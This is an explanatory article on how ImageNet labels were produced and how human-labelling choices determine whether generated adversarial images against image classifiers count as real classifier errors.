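# Ambiguous and meaningless images in ImageNet-style labelling, and what they do to claims about classifier robustness

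## When is a classifier wrong about an image?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one name from a fixed list of classes. Researchers test it on labelled pictures and report its accuracy, the share of pictures for which its answer matches the label. The usual test is ImageNet-1k, a 2012 collection of web photographs in 1,000 classes. Accuracy on ImageNet-1k is still the most commonly reported number in visual recognition, according to *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026).

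A classifier can do well on ordinary photographs and badly on adversarial examples, which are inputs that somebody makes or chooses so that a classifier gets them wrong. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier still labels correctly under attack. Even classifiers trained to resist attacks lose a good deal of accuracy. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports that Swin-L, one of the best of these classifiers, labels 79.7% of a sample of ImageNet photographs correctly, and 62.3% when an attacker may alter the pixels slightly.

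People use such scores to judge how far they can trust a model. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a self-driving car whose vision system reports with high confidence that nobody is in front of it when somebody is. If some of the "errors" in a score come from pictures that no person could name either, the score is poor evidence of whether that vision system can be trusted.

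### How ImageNet got its labels

For an ordinary photograph, the right answer is whatever label ImageNet has for it. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes where those labels came from. ImageNet's creators picked 1,000 classes from WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns in a hierarchy of meanings, so that no class sits above another. Then they queried image search engines for each class. To find more pictures, they expanded the queries, adding "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound" for "whippet", and translated them into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. Each photograph therefore started out labelled with the class whose query had found it.

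Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks, became involved only after this step. They saw the definition of one class and a set of candidate photographs, and marked the ones that contained an object of that class. They were instructed to do so even if the object was partly hidden or the scene was cluttered. Several workers voted on each photograph, and it entered the dataset only with a "convincing majority". The number of votes varied by class. For example, agreement on a Burmese cat might require five workers, and agreement on a cat far fewer. This produced about 1.2 million training photographs, 50,000 for validation and 100,000 for testing, each with exactly one label.

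Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 of the test photographs by hand and found 5 errors, a precision of 99.7%. But the workers judged only whether a photograph contained the proposed object, not which of the 1,000 classes fit it best. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020) point out in *From ImageNet to Image Classification* that the workers did not even know what the other classes were. ImageNet has 24 terrier breeds, and a non-expert shown a small brown terrier with the name of the wrong terrier breed will probably accept it. Volkov and colleagues, whose annotators looked for objects from all the classes, count about 12% of the validation labels as incorrect.

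Many photographs also have more than one correct label. Tsipras and colleagues re-annotated 10,000 ImageNet photographs and found objects from at least two classes in 2,156. In 650 of those, most annotators thought the ImageNet label did not describe the main object. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) shows a photograph of a desk labelled "computer mouse" that contains objects from at least 11 other classes, including a keyboard, a monitor, a printer and the desk itself. The paper also identifies classes that overlap in meaning, such as "laptop" and "notebook".

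This affects what counts as an error even without an attacker. Tsipras and colleagues found that accuracy was roughly 10% lower on photographs with several objects than it was overall. When they accepted the label of any object in the picture, the gap almost disappeared, even though the classifiers' answers were the same.

### The classifier's answer and the human answer

A standard ImageNet classifier computes a score for each of the 1,000 classes, turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one, and returns the class with the highest probability. It has no output for "none of these", so it returns one of the classes even when the image is random static.

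Write $f(x)$ for the classifier's answer on an image $x$. To call that answer wrong, one needs something to compare it with, and researchers call this second function the oracle, $o(x)$. An early definition, in *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers against Adversarial Examples* (2016), is a "decision process generating ground truth labels", which for images often means a group of human annotators. An error is then a disagreement:

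$$f(x) \neq o(x)$$

The two functions do not cover the same images. *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song, Kushman and colleagues, 2018) defines $f$ for every image in $\mathcal{I}$, the set of all digital images, but defines $o$ only for images in a smaller set $\mathcal{O}$. For an image $x$ outside $\mathcal{O}$, the classifier still outputs a class, but there is no $o(x)$ to compare it with, so the output is neither right nor wrong in the plain sense.

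The boundary of $\mathcal{O}$ is partly a matter of choice. Song and colleagues intend it to contain the images that look realistic to people. Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs*, widen it to any input with a recognisable class, realistic or not. The wider set seems to fit better with what people ordinarily mean by a mistake, because they would say a classifier is wrong if it labels a crude drawing of a dog "teapot".

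One can also extend the oracle to cover every input. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, add a "garbage class", written $\bot$, for inputs that people cannot label. An ordinary classifier can never output $\bot$, so if one applied $f(x) \neq o(x)$ to every input, every such classifier would be wrong about every garbage image. Tramèr and colleagues avoid this by defining the goal of robust classification as agreeing with the oracle on inputs to which the oracle assigns a class other than $\bot$.

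Human labellers can be mistaken too. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, regards them as perhaps the best approximation to the truth in object recognition, but not its definition, since people also fall for optical illusions. Volkov and colleagues describe a photograph of a snake that ImageNet labels a Saharan horned viper. The snake is actually a sidewinder, which looks nearly identical to non-experts, and the annotators confirmed this by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah. A generated picture of a snake has no real animal behind it, so a label for it can be checked only against the request that produced it and what people see in it.

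### Where the label of an attack image comes from

Asking people about every attack image is slow and expensive, so researchers usually get $o(x)$ by a shortcut. Each of the two common shortcuts goes with a different kind of attack.

A pixel-bounded attack starts from a labelled photograph $x'$ and may change each pixel only within a fixed limit $\epsilon$:

$$\|x - x'\|_\infty \leq \epsilon$$

Reznik and colleagues use the limit 4/255 for the attack on Swin-L above. Colour values in a digital image run from 0 to 255, so the attack may change each value by at most 4. Song and colleagues define a successful attack of this kind by the condition $f(x') = o(x') = o(x) \neq f(x)$. This means that the classifier was right about the photograph $x'$, the altered image $x$ still shows the same class, and the classifier now gives a different answer. The researcher can get $o(x')$ from the dataset and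 compute both values of $f$, but normally assumes that $o(x) = o(x')$.

Goodfellow describes this as propagating labels from nearby labelled examples, and says the reason is cost. On this account the changes can be visible. Ideally $\epsilon$ is as large as it can be without changing the class, because a larger $\epsilon$ tests the classifier on more images. The test therefore depends on someone having chosen $\epsilon$ well. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) defines the oracle as the label a human is likely to assign, and notes that for an altered image this could differ from the original label. Propagating labels also assumes that the original photograph was labelled correctly.

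An unrestricted adversarial example can have any form. Song and colleagues define the set of them as

$$\{x \in \mathcal{O} : o(x) \neq f(x)\}$$

which includes every successful pixel-bounded attack and a great deal more. An attacker can make such images from scratch with a class-conditional generator, a model that produces images on request for a named class. It takes random numbers $z$ and a class $y$ and returns an image $g(z, y)$. Song and colleagues search for values of $z$ that give an image the classifier gets wrong; Dunn and colleagues retrain the generator itself against the classifier. Either way there is no photograph nearby to lend the image its label. The attacker uses $y$, the class requested from the generator, and counts a success when $f(g(z, y)) \neq y$.

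That assumes the generator produced an image of the class the attacker requested, i.e. $o(g(z, y)) = y$. Dunn and colleagues state this assumption and paid workers to test it on generated handwritten digits, where it held for 80% of the images from their untargeted attack (one that aims for any wrong answer). They also explain that the generator could instead produce images that look like the class the attacker wants the classifier to name. If the attacker requests a dog, the generator produces something that looks like a cat, and the classifier answers "cat", the attack counts as a success although the classifier was right. Searching for images where the classifier's answer differs from the requested class makes this more of a problem, since a badly generated dog passes the test $f(x) \neq y$ just as a real error does.

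In both kinds of attack, the image has an intended label, which is either the original photograph's label or the class requested from the generator. The perceived class is what human labellers see in the image. An adversarial image is valid if its perceived class matches its intended label.

### Six things people may see

An attacker might ask an image generator for a golden retriever and keep trying until the classifier labels the result "teddy bear". The resulting image might be half-formed, with tan fur, one round ear and something like a muzzle, while the rest runs into the background. A researcher who trusts the intended label would record a classifier error, but whether it is one depends on what people see in the image.

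| Human verdict | What people might answer | Is "teddy bear" an error? |
|---|---|---|
| The intended label | A golden retriever | Yes |
| Another listed class | A teddy bear, or a chow | No for the teddy bear, yes for the chow |
| Several listed classes | A golden retriever holding a teddy bear | No, if any fitting label counts |
| A clear object outside the list | A fawn | The classifier had no right answer available |
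| Unclear | Some animal, perhaps a dog | There is no agreed class to compare it with |
| Meaningless | Tan texture, no object or scene | There is nothing to compare it with |

A true error is a wrong answer on an image whose class people can tell. The classifier's answer on the golden retriever is a true error, and the image is also a valid adversarial image. The chow image is not valid, because the generator failed to preserve the intended label, but the classifier is still wrong about it. Throwing out every image that lost its intended label would therefore discard some true errors along with the false ones.

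ImageNet has no class for deer, so a classifier cannot label a picture of a fawn correctly. If it answers "teddy bear", that description is false, but the fault is in the list of labels. *Designing Adversarially Resilient Classifiers using Resilient Feature Engineering* (2018) uses the term "nonsense input" for anything that no available label fits, such as a clear picture of a dog when the only labels are "stop sign" and "cup". The term is a little misleading, because people have no difficulty with the picture. Volkov and colleagues found the same problem in ordinary photographs, with no object from any listed class in 3.8% of the validation set.

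An unclear image seems to show something, but labellers cannot decide on its class. How much this excuses the classifier depends on which classes they are considering. If they hesitate between a dog and a stuffed toy, "teddy bear" is a reasonable guess. If they all see a dog but cannot settle on the breed, "teddy bear" is wrong whichever breed is correct. ImageNet has 120 dog breeds, so the second case should not be rare.

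In a meaningless image, labellers recognise no object or scene. One can still criticise the classifier's confidence on such an image, but that is a separate standard from whether its label is correct. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, discuss "rubbish class" inputs, which a person would put in none of the categories. They would like a classifier with no "none" output to spread its probability almost evenly over the classes, and they count it as an error if any single class gets more than 0.5. By that rule, answering "teddy bear" is an error at 90% confidence but not at 2%. Reznik and colleagues agree that a confident answer on such an image shows a clear discrepancy between model and human judgement. But they consider it a less direct test of whether the two draw the same boundaries between classes, since training teaches a classifier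 to tell the listed classes from one another, and not necessarily from images that contain no object.

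## How generators produce images that people cannot classify

An attacker who asks a generator for a golden retriever may get a tan smear for two reasons. The generator may be bad at golden retrievers and would have produced the smear without any attack. Or it may have produced a decent image of one at first, which the attack then altered until neither the classifier nor people could recognise it. The finished image is usually not enough to determine which happened.

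The first cause matters more than one might expect, because a search for misclassified images also finds the generator's own failures. Suppose, for illustration, that a generator gets 2% of its images wrong and a classifier misclassifies 1% of the rest. Out of 1,000 images, 20 fail to show the requested class and about 10 are true classifier errors. If an attacker keeps every image whose predicted class differs from the requested one, two thirds of the collection could be generator failures. A more accurate classifier raises that share because it makes fewer errors on the correctly generated images.

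### Turning a generator against a classifier

The early attacks used generative adversarial networks (GANs), which consist of two neural networks trained together. The discriminator learns to distinguish the generator's images from real ones, while the generator learns to make images that are harder to distinguish. After training, the random numbers $z$ determine the details that class $y$ does not specify, such as the slant of a digit or the pose of a dog.

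An attacker can connect such a generator to the classifier and calculate how a small change at one end affects the answer at the other. The attack then goes as follows:

1. Choose a class $y$ and random numbers $z$, and generate the image $g(z, y)$.
2. Give the image to the classifier and read off its confidence in $y$ and in every other class.
3. Calculate which small change would lower the confidence in $y$ relative to some other class.
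4. Make that change, generate the image again, and repeat until the classifier's answer is no longer $y$.

At step 4, Song and colleagues change the numbers $z$, while Dunn and colleagues change the generator. No person looks at the image during the loop, so the attacker needs another way to keep it in class $y$.

### Searching the generator's inputs

Song and colleagues used a type of GAN with an auxiliary classifier, an extra component that learns to name the class of an image. To find an image of class $y_{\text{source}}$ that the attacked classifier calls $y_{\text{target}}$, they search for the $z$ that gives the lowest value of

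$$L_{\text{target}} + \lambda_1 L_{\text{near}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{source}}$$

They set the two weights, $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, by hand. The first term does the fooling:

$$L_{\text{target}} = -\log f(y_{\text{target}} \mid g(z, y_{\text{source}}))$$

It falls as the attacked classifier becomes more confident in the wrong class. The second term keeps the search near its random starting point $z^0$:

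$$L_{\text{near}} = \operatorname{mean}_i\ \max(0,\ |z_i - z_i^0| - \epsilon)$$

Here $z_i$ is the $i$-th number in $z$. The term is zero as long as every number stays within $\epsilon$ of where it began. Its stated purpose is variety, since the search might otherwise arrive at the same image every time. The last term is

$$L_{\text{source}} = -\log c(y_{\text{source}} \mid g(z, y_{\text{source}}))$$

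where $c$ is the auxiliary classifier's confidence that the image still shows the requested class. This is the only term that checks the class of the finished image, and it does so by asking a second classifier. Song and colleagues hypothesise that the two classifiers' mistakes are relatively uncorrelated. On handwritten digits they set $\lambda_2$ to zero, so there the image stayed in its class only because of the generator's training and the limit on $z$.

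They tested the attack on MNIST (small greyscale handwritten digits), SVHN (house numbers from Google Street View) and CelebA (celebrity faces, which the classifier sorted as male or female). They chose these datasets partly because workers find the labels less ambiguous than those of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. ImageNet, which includes 120 dog breeds, would presumably have been even harder for workers to label.

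Five Mechanical Turk workers labelled each image. They could pick any of the classes, or "N/A" if the image did not look legitimate or belonged to no class. The majority vote counted as the true label. This procedure correctly labelled 99.6% of ordinary MNIST digits.

The main test used two digit classifiers with certified defences, which come with a mathematical guarantee against pixel changes below a given size. Song and colleagues made 1,000 images meant to show each digit, all of which the classifier misread. The majority of workers saw the intended digit in 86.6% of the images against one classifier and 88.8% against the other. The rate was above 96% for eights but only 48.3% and 57.3% for ones, so about half of the apparent errors on ones were on images that people did not see as ones.

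A majority vote also hides disagreement among the workers, because three votes out of five count the same as five. All five workers gave the same label to between 40% and 55% of the adversarial images, depending on the dataset. This suggests that a fair number of the images were less clear than the 86.6% and 88.8% imply. It does not mean that half were unclear, because one careless worker is enough to break unanimity.

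Song and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to think the classifier is wrong when its answer differs from the requested class. A generator turns a short list of numbers, $z$, into many pixels, while a classifier turns many pixels into a few scores. They prove that for a typical random linear function, the average effect of small input changes on each output has an upper bound that grows with the number of inputs. If neural networks behave similarly, a small change to $z$ should alter each pixel only slightly, whereas small changes to thousands of pixels can add up to a large change in the classifier's scores. The classifier's answer should therefore change before the object in the image does.

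They acknowledge that this argument rests on strong assumptions. It also covers only small steps away from a good image, so it doesn't apply to an image that was bad to begin with. The results for the digit one show how inaccurate it can be in practice.

### Retraining the generator

Dunn and colleagues leave $z$ random and retrain the generator so that it produces misleading images by default. They do this by adding a fooling loss to the ordinary GAN loss, which rewards realism. For an untargeted attack the fooling loss is

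$$\ell_{\text{fool}} = f(\hat{x})_y - \max_{c \neq y} f(\hat{x})_c$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the generated image and $f(\hat{x})_c$ is the classifier's confidence in class $c$. The loss is positive while the classifier still prefers the requested class and negative once it prefers another. For a targeted attack, the corresponding loss compares the target class with its strongest rival.

Simply adding the two losses together crippled the training. To find out why, Dunn and colleagues computed the gradient of each loss at every training step, i.e. the direction of change in the generator that affects that loss most. They scaled both gradients to length one and projected one onto the other:

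$$\frac{\nabla \ell_{\text{ordinary}} \cdot \nabla \ell_{\text{fool}}}{\|\nabla \ell_{\text{ordinary}}\| \, \|\nabla \ell_{\text{fool}}\|}$$

A value of 1 means that the two directions coincide, 0 that they are unrelated and −1 that they are opposite. For randomly chosen directions, the magnitude would rarely exceed 0.001. When the generator trained from scratch on both losses, the value tended towards −1, so a step that made the images more misleading became almost exactly a step that made them less realistic by the discriminator's standard.

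Starting from a generator that had already trained for realism alone reduced the conflict a good deal. Dunn and colleagues also replaced the sum of the losses with a product:

$$\ell_{\text{finetune}} = s(\ell_{\text{ordinary}}) \cdot s(\ell_{\text{fool}} - \kappa), \qquad s(l) = \begin{cases} 1 + e^{l} & \text{if } l \leq 0 \\ 2 + l & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The function $s$ flattens below zero, so the generator gains little by making an already misclassified image more misleading. The constant $\kappa$ sets how confidently wrong the classifier must be before $s$ flattens, and they used $\kappa = 0$.

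Even so, the gradient from the fooling loss dominated training. The share of misclassified images rose to almost 100%, but the images became noticeably unrealistic, and Dunn and colleagues warn that their correct label may change as a result. They therefore introduced an "attack rate" $\mu$. Each training step uses the combined loss with probability $\mu$ and the ordinary realism loss otherwise. They set $\mu$ to 0.1, so about nine steps in ten used only the realism loss. A higher $\mu$ produces more misclassified images but makes the images less realistic, so the raw fooling rate of such an attack depends partly on the attacker's choice of $\mu$.

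In the human check on MNIST, an average of 80% of the untargeted images kept their intended label, but the share again varied by digit, from 53% for threes to 95% for zeros. Ones kept their label 87% of the time, although they did worst under Song and colleagues' attack, so the digit alone can't explain that earlier result. Targeted attacks varied even more. When the attack requested a zero and aimed for the answer "seven", 99% of the images kept their label, but when it requested a three and aimed for "zero", only 43% did. Dunn and colleagues publish only the share of matches, so the other 57% could have looked like zeros, in which case the classifier was right, or like nothing in particular.

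They also ran a comparison that helps to separate the two causes of bad images. They produced digits with the generator as it was before the fooling loss and kept the few that the classifier misread. Only 66% of those showed the intended digit in the untargeted case and 58% in the targeted case, against 80% for both after retraining. The share rose because retraining produced many more true errors, which diluted the failures, and not because the images improved. Before retraining, the generator fooled the classifier so rarely that its occasional malformed digits made up about a third of the misread images in the untargeted case.

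Retraining the generator for the attack must also have pushed some digits out of their class that would otherwise have stayed in it. The retrained generator produced misread images vastly more often, so a fifth of those images is a larger share of its total output than a third of the misread images was before retraining.

Whether 80% is good enough depends on the purpose. In *Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks*, Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2021) apply a related method to ImageNet and cite their own earlier human study, which found about the same figure. They consider it "certainly high enough to reveal faults". That seems right, because a single true error proves that a fault exists. But anyone who reports the share of successful attacks as an error rate would count one image in five wrongly.

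On ImageNet, Dunn and colleagues retrained BigGAN, then the leading generator for that dataset, to attack a standard classifier, ResNet-152. Within 40 training steps, the classifier misclassified more than 99% of the images. The targeted attacks were harder, taking on the order of 100 steps before more than 10% of the images received the target label. Image quality typically fell from 70 to 12 on the Inception Score, an automatic measure that is high when a separate classifier assigns each image confidently to one class and the images together cover many classes. Dunn and colleagues speculate that much longer training would recover some of the lost realism.

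The Inception Score is based on a classifier's answers, so it is an imperfect guide to what people would recognise. An attack that also misleads the scoring classifier could lower the score without making the images less clear to a person. Nobody labelled these ImageNet images by hand, so there is no count of how many still showed the requested class.

### Why fooling and recognisability pull apart

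An attack can lower a good classifier's confidence that an image shows a three in broadly two ways. It can exploit a quirk of the classifier that people do not notice, or it can remove what makes the image a three. At step 3, the attack makes whatever change lowers the confidence fastest, regardless of which kind it is.

A defence that removes the quirks should therefore leave the attacker with more of the second kind. Dunn and colleagues found some evidence for this when they repeated their MNIST experiment against an undefended network. 90% of the untargeted images kept their intended label, compared with 80% against the network with a robustness guarantee. This compares only two networks, but if the pattern holds generally, raw attack success rates are most inflated for the most robust classifiers and understate the gains from defences.

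An image can also be ambiguous because of where the search stops. Many attacks end as soon as the classifier's answer changes, which leaves the image close to the boundary between two classes. If the classifier has learned roughly the same boundary as people, the image will look ambiguous to them too. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) describes experiments that target such boundaries to study how people's perception varies. With earlier methods, participants often could not recognise the images and answered almost at random. To address this, the experiments used a diffusion model trained on real handwriting, which kept the images looking more like digits.

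### Changing style or fine detail

Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, criticise the search by Song and colleagues because requiring two classifiers to disagree about an image degrades its quality, and because a small change in $z$ can cause a large change in the picture. Their own attack uses StyleGAN, a generator with separate inputs for large and small features. Its style variables control things like the viewpoint, furniture and colours in a picture of a bedroom, while its noise variables control only fine detail.

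The attack starts from an ordinary generated image and changes one of these sets of variables in small steps. In the untargeted version, each step moves the image towards the class to which the classifier assigns the lowest probability, and the classifier's answer usually changes after 2 to 10 steps.

Poursaeed and colleagues tested 2,400 style-based and 2,400 noise-based images from the LSUN dataset, covering ten kinds of scene plus cars and cats. Three workers labelled each image. The majority vote matched the intended label for 99.7% of the noise-based images and 98.7% of the style-based ones, so about 7 noise-based and 31 style-based images failed. Poursaeed and colleagues write that, in a few cases, the coarser style changes made images unrecognisable or led workers to give wrong answers.

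These figures are much better than those for the digit attacks, probably for several reasons. The attack begins with a good image and takes only a few steps. The twelve classes are also far apart, so a distorted bedroom still looks more like a bedroom than a church, and the same attack on 120 dog breeds might well have given different results. Finally, the workers chose from a list of possible labels, apparently with no way to decline.

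When Poursaeed and colleagues retrained a classifier on adversarial images, they used only those that had fooled it within 10 steps, to avoid the unrealistic images that a longer search might produce.

### What goes wrong in diffusion images

Most recent work uses diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in many small steps, typically following a text prompt. Their images are far more convincing than those of early GANs, but still contain mistakes. *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues, 2025) showed website visitors 149 real photographs and 450 images of people made with Midjourney, Firefly and Stable Diffusion. They correctly identified the generated images 76% of the time.

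Kamali and colleagues sort the flaws into five types:

- **Anatomical:** extra or missing fingers, or the bodies of two people merging.
- **Stylistic:** waxy skin, or an overly cinematic look.
- **Functional:** a guitar with slack strings, garbled text on a shirt, or a backpack strap that turns into part of a jacket.
- **Physical:** shadows that point in different directions, or a reflection that does not match.
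- **Sociocultural:** a selfie with a bear, or swimwear at a funeral.

Most of these flaws make an image look fake without making its class unclear, as with a guitar whose strings are slack. Flaws probably interfere more with classification when objects run together or small details come out wrong, since many ImageNet classes differ only in details. Kamali and colleagues picked their 450 images from more than 3,000, leaving out those that looked fake at first glance, so unselected output should contain more flaws of every type.

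### How often people recognise generated test images

Software engineers have studied this question because they use generators to test classifiers for bugs. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, call a test image valid if a person can confidently give it a label from the classifier's domain. They point out that this differs from realism, since an altered picture of a dog can look extremely unrealistic and still be recognisable as an animal. It is also a weaker requirement than the one for a valid adversarial image, which must show the intended label, not just any label. Below, "recognisable" means valid in Riccio and Tonella's sense.

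A study of five test generators and three classification tasks attributes images that people cannot classify to the size of the space that a generator searches. Only a tiny fraction of all possible combinations of pixel values are meaningful pictures for a given task, and a search can easily stray outside that fraction. Automatic checks accepted 84% of the generated images, but the images did not always keep their expected label. The checks agreed with human assessors 78% of the time and had trouble with complex datasets.

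The checks compress an image and rebuild it with a network trained on the classifier's training data. If the rebuilt version differs too much from the original, they reject the image as unfamiliar. This can catch a smeared image, but a clear picture of a listed class should pass even if it is the wrong class.

In *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) therefore relied on people. They compared three generators on two ImageNet classes, teddy bear and pizza. One was a variational autoencoder (VAE), an older type that compresses a real photograph and rebuilds it with changes. The others were BigGAN and Stable Diffusion 1.5, which they had fine-tuned on the two classes.

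For each generator and class, they made 100 starting images and discarded those the classifier already got wrong, which removed many of the generator's own failures before the attack began. They made 25 slightly altered versions of each remaining image, kept those closest to being misclassified, and combined and altered them again. They repeated this for up to 250 rounds, stopping at the first misclassified image. Two people then labelled each result as the expected class, one of the eight classes the classifier most often gave instead, "another real-world object" or "no real-world objects".

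The table gives the results for the smaller of two step sizes.

| Requested class | Generator | Starting images read correctly, of 100 | Misread after the search | Recognisable | Kept the intended label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teddy bear | VAE | 14 | 14 | 11 | 9 |
| Teddy bear | BigGAN | 85 | 85 | 63 | 23 |
| Teddy bear | Stable Diffusion | 87 | 86 | 79 | 39 |
| Pizza | VAE | 25 | 25 | 23 | 21 |
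| Pizza | BigGAN | 99 | 87 | 77 | 36 |
| Pizza | Stable Diffusion | 73 | 71 | 70 | 65 |

The VAE mostly failed before the attack, since the classifier recognised only 14 of its 100 teddy bears. Stable Diffusion rarely produced anything unrecognisable, but its images often didn't show the intended class. A researcher who trusted the prompts would report 86 errors on teddy bears, but people confirmed the intended class in 39 of them, or 45%. For pizza, with the same generator and classifier, people confirmed it in 65 of 71 errors, or 92%. The rate of label preservation for one class is therefore a poor guide to the rate for another.

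Maryam and colleagues do not report what people saw in the other 40 recognisable "teddy bears". If people saw the class that the classifier named, the classifier was right. Some of the images may also have been unclear, since the procedure as described required the two assessors to agree that an image showed something from the domain, but not on what it showed.

Maryam and colleagues found no clear evidence that larger steps do more damage. With the larger step size, the share of recognisable Stable Diffusion teddy bear images that kept their label rose from 49% to 56%, while the share for pizza fell from 93% to 86%.

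The guidance scale, which controls how closely Stable Diffusion follows the prompt, may also have contributed to the losses. Maryam and colleagues used 3.5 for the starting images and 1.4 for the altered ones, and they describe lower values as meaning "a looser connection to the prompt". Some of the teddy bears may have disappeared because the prompt had less influence, not because the search pushed them towards another class. Separating these causes would require images made at 1.4 without any attack.

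A newer generator does not always produce more recognisable images. On MNIST with the larger steps, people recognised a digit in only 40% of the misclassified images from Stable Diffusion, compared with 74% of those from the VAE. Maryam and colleagues think Stable Diffusion did poorly on greyscale digits because it was originally trained on colour images.

Generated images keep their labels much more often when the generator isn't steered towards a classifier's mistakes. *DILLEMA* (2025) presents a method that uses a language model and a diffusion model to alter existing photographs while keeping the labelled object. Human assessors checked 300 altered ImageNet images and found only one that had lost its label. On driving scenes, the method preserved roads in 98.9% of cases but pedestrians in only 84.6%. The pedestrian figure comes from only 13 images on which the assessors agreed, though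 a generator would plausibly lose a pedestrian more easily than a road.

The newest attacks try to steer a generator towards images that the classifier gets wrong without degrading those images. Weissl, Riccio and colleagues (2026), in *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*, attach a small trainable network to an unchanged diffusion model. For each test image, they adjust the small network, working backwards from the finished picture, until the classifier gives the wrong answer. They report that earlier methods, which alter or recombine the generator's inputs, often leave visible artefacts or distorted structures that make a failure hard to interpret. Human raters judged the new images up to 90% more realistic, though a realistic image can still show the wrong class.

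## What labellers are allowed to answer

Suppose five people look at a generated image of a half-formed golden retriever, and none of them can tell what it is. If the form allows only ten answers, all of them classes, the researcher will still collect five class labels.

The table shows roughly how a careful labeller would respond to three images under the common question formats. The requested class is always golden retriever, and the list of classes has no deer.

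| The labeller's task | A clear fawn | Some animal, perhaps a dog | Tan texture, no object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick one class from a list | The nearest class | A guess | A guess |
| Say yes or no to "golden retriever" | No | Depends how strict the labeller is | No |
| Say yes, no or unclear | No | Unclear | No or unclear |
| Choose "golden retriever", "something else", "unclear" or "nothing meaningful" | Something else | Unclear | Nothing meaningful |
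| Rate every listed class from 0 to 100% | 0% for all | Middling ratings for a few | 0% for all |

### Choosing from a list

In a forced choice, labellers must pick one of the listed classes. If an image has no class, they can only guess, and the guess is recorded in the same way as a sincere answer.

A majority vote removes some of these guesses, and it removes more when the list of classes is longer. If five people choose at random between two classes, one class always gets at least three votes. With ten classes, that happens about 9% of the time. Accidental majorities are more common in practice because people don't guess at random, and a colour or an outline may draw several of them to the same class. These shared guesses matter a great deal in forced-choice experiments on nonsense images.

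Researchers can also force a choice through their quality checks. In one task, Tsipras and colleagues showed annotators a photograph with a few possible labels and told them to pick the most likely one if they were unsure about an object. They then ignored any response that selected no label or contained contradictory answers, and ignored everything from annotators whose responses failed these checks more than a third of the time. This removed 1,269 of 59,580 responses.

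Discarding empty responses makes sense for ImageNet photographs, where they usually mean that an annotator was careless. For a set of generated images, the same rule would discard the honest answers to every meaningless image, and might also exclude the most honest annotators.

### Yes or no for one class

ImageNet's original labellers judged one class at a time, answering yes or no. In this format, everybody should answer "no" to a meaningless image, which is better than guessing a class. But a "no" doesn't show whether the labeller saw a fawn, a blur or nothing. People also say yes too readily when they are shown only one class name.

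Tsipras and colleagues measured how readily annotators accept labels other than ImageNet's. For each of 10,000 photographs, they collected about 14 possible labels: ImageNet's own and the five highest-ranked answers from each of ten classifiers. Nine annotators judged each label separately by ticking the matching photographs on a page of 48. For nearly 40% of the photographs, annotators chose another label at least as often as ImageNet's, and for more than 70%, they chose another at least half as often. Even when annotators thought a photograph contained a single object, they often accepted as many as ten classes for it.

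Tsipras and colleagues then put the most plausible labels for each photograph side by side and asked for one label per object. Annotators now chose far fewer labels, so the question, rather than the photographs, must have produced much of the earlier agreement. Even then, the label they chose for the main object matched ImageNet's only about 80% of the time.

The quality checks on the yes-or-no pages may have contributed to the leniency. Each page included at least five control photographs that ImageNet assigned to the class in question, and Tsipras and colleagues discarded a page if the annotator ticked fewer than 40% of them. This catches people who tick too few boxes, but somebody who ticked all 48 would have passed.

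Lenient labellers can make a classifier's reasonable answer to an adversarial image look like an error. If they say yes to "golden retriever" and the classifier answered "teddy bear", the researcher records a true error. But the same labellers might also have said yes to "teddy bear", which would make the classifier's answer about as good as the intended label. To find out, the researcher has to ask about both labels, preferably at the same time. When Tsipras and colleagues had annotators judge classifiers' apparent mistakes on ordinary photographs, the annotators accepted a large share of the classifiers' labels.

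### Adding "unclear"

Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, relabelled ImageNet's validation photographs and let raters express uncertainty. Raters saw a photograph with up to eight labels. For each label, they answered "yes" if they were 95% sure it applied, "no" if they were 95% sure it didn't, and "maybe" otherwise.

Allowing "maybe" as an answer separates doubt from denial, but that distinction can be lost when the answers are combined. Beyer and colleagues used a statistical model that estimates how often each rater errs, and reduced the five ratings to a single decision to keep or drop the label. A photograph that got only "maybe" answers and one that got only "no" answers could therefore both end up with no label. They discarded the 3,163 photographs left without a label.

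Beyer and colleagues also checked the classifiers' remaining mistakes. Raters saw the photograph, the classifier's answer, the supposedly correct labels and example photographs of the classes involved. They could call the answer a clear mistake, not a mistake, or undecidable. More accurate classifiers made fewer clear mistakes, and raters considered a significant fraction of the other "mistakes" to be correct answers. A smaller but "non-negligible" number were undecidable. Beyer and colleagues attribute these to classes that non-experts find hard or impossible to tell apart, and suggest that measuring further progress on them may require experts.

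In this check, whether an image is "undecidable" depends largely on who the raters are. A dog breeder could probably tell two terriers apart in a photograph that other raters can't label. But if a generated image doesn't show any definite breed, the breeder can't label it any better than they can. A single "unclear" button for generated images combines both kinds of doubt, so the researchers who use it won't know whether hiring experts would help.

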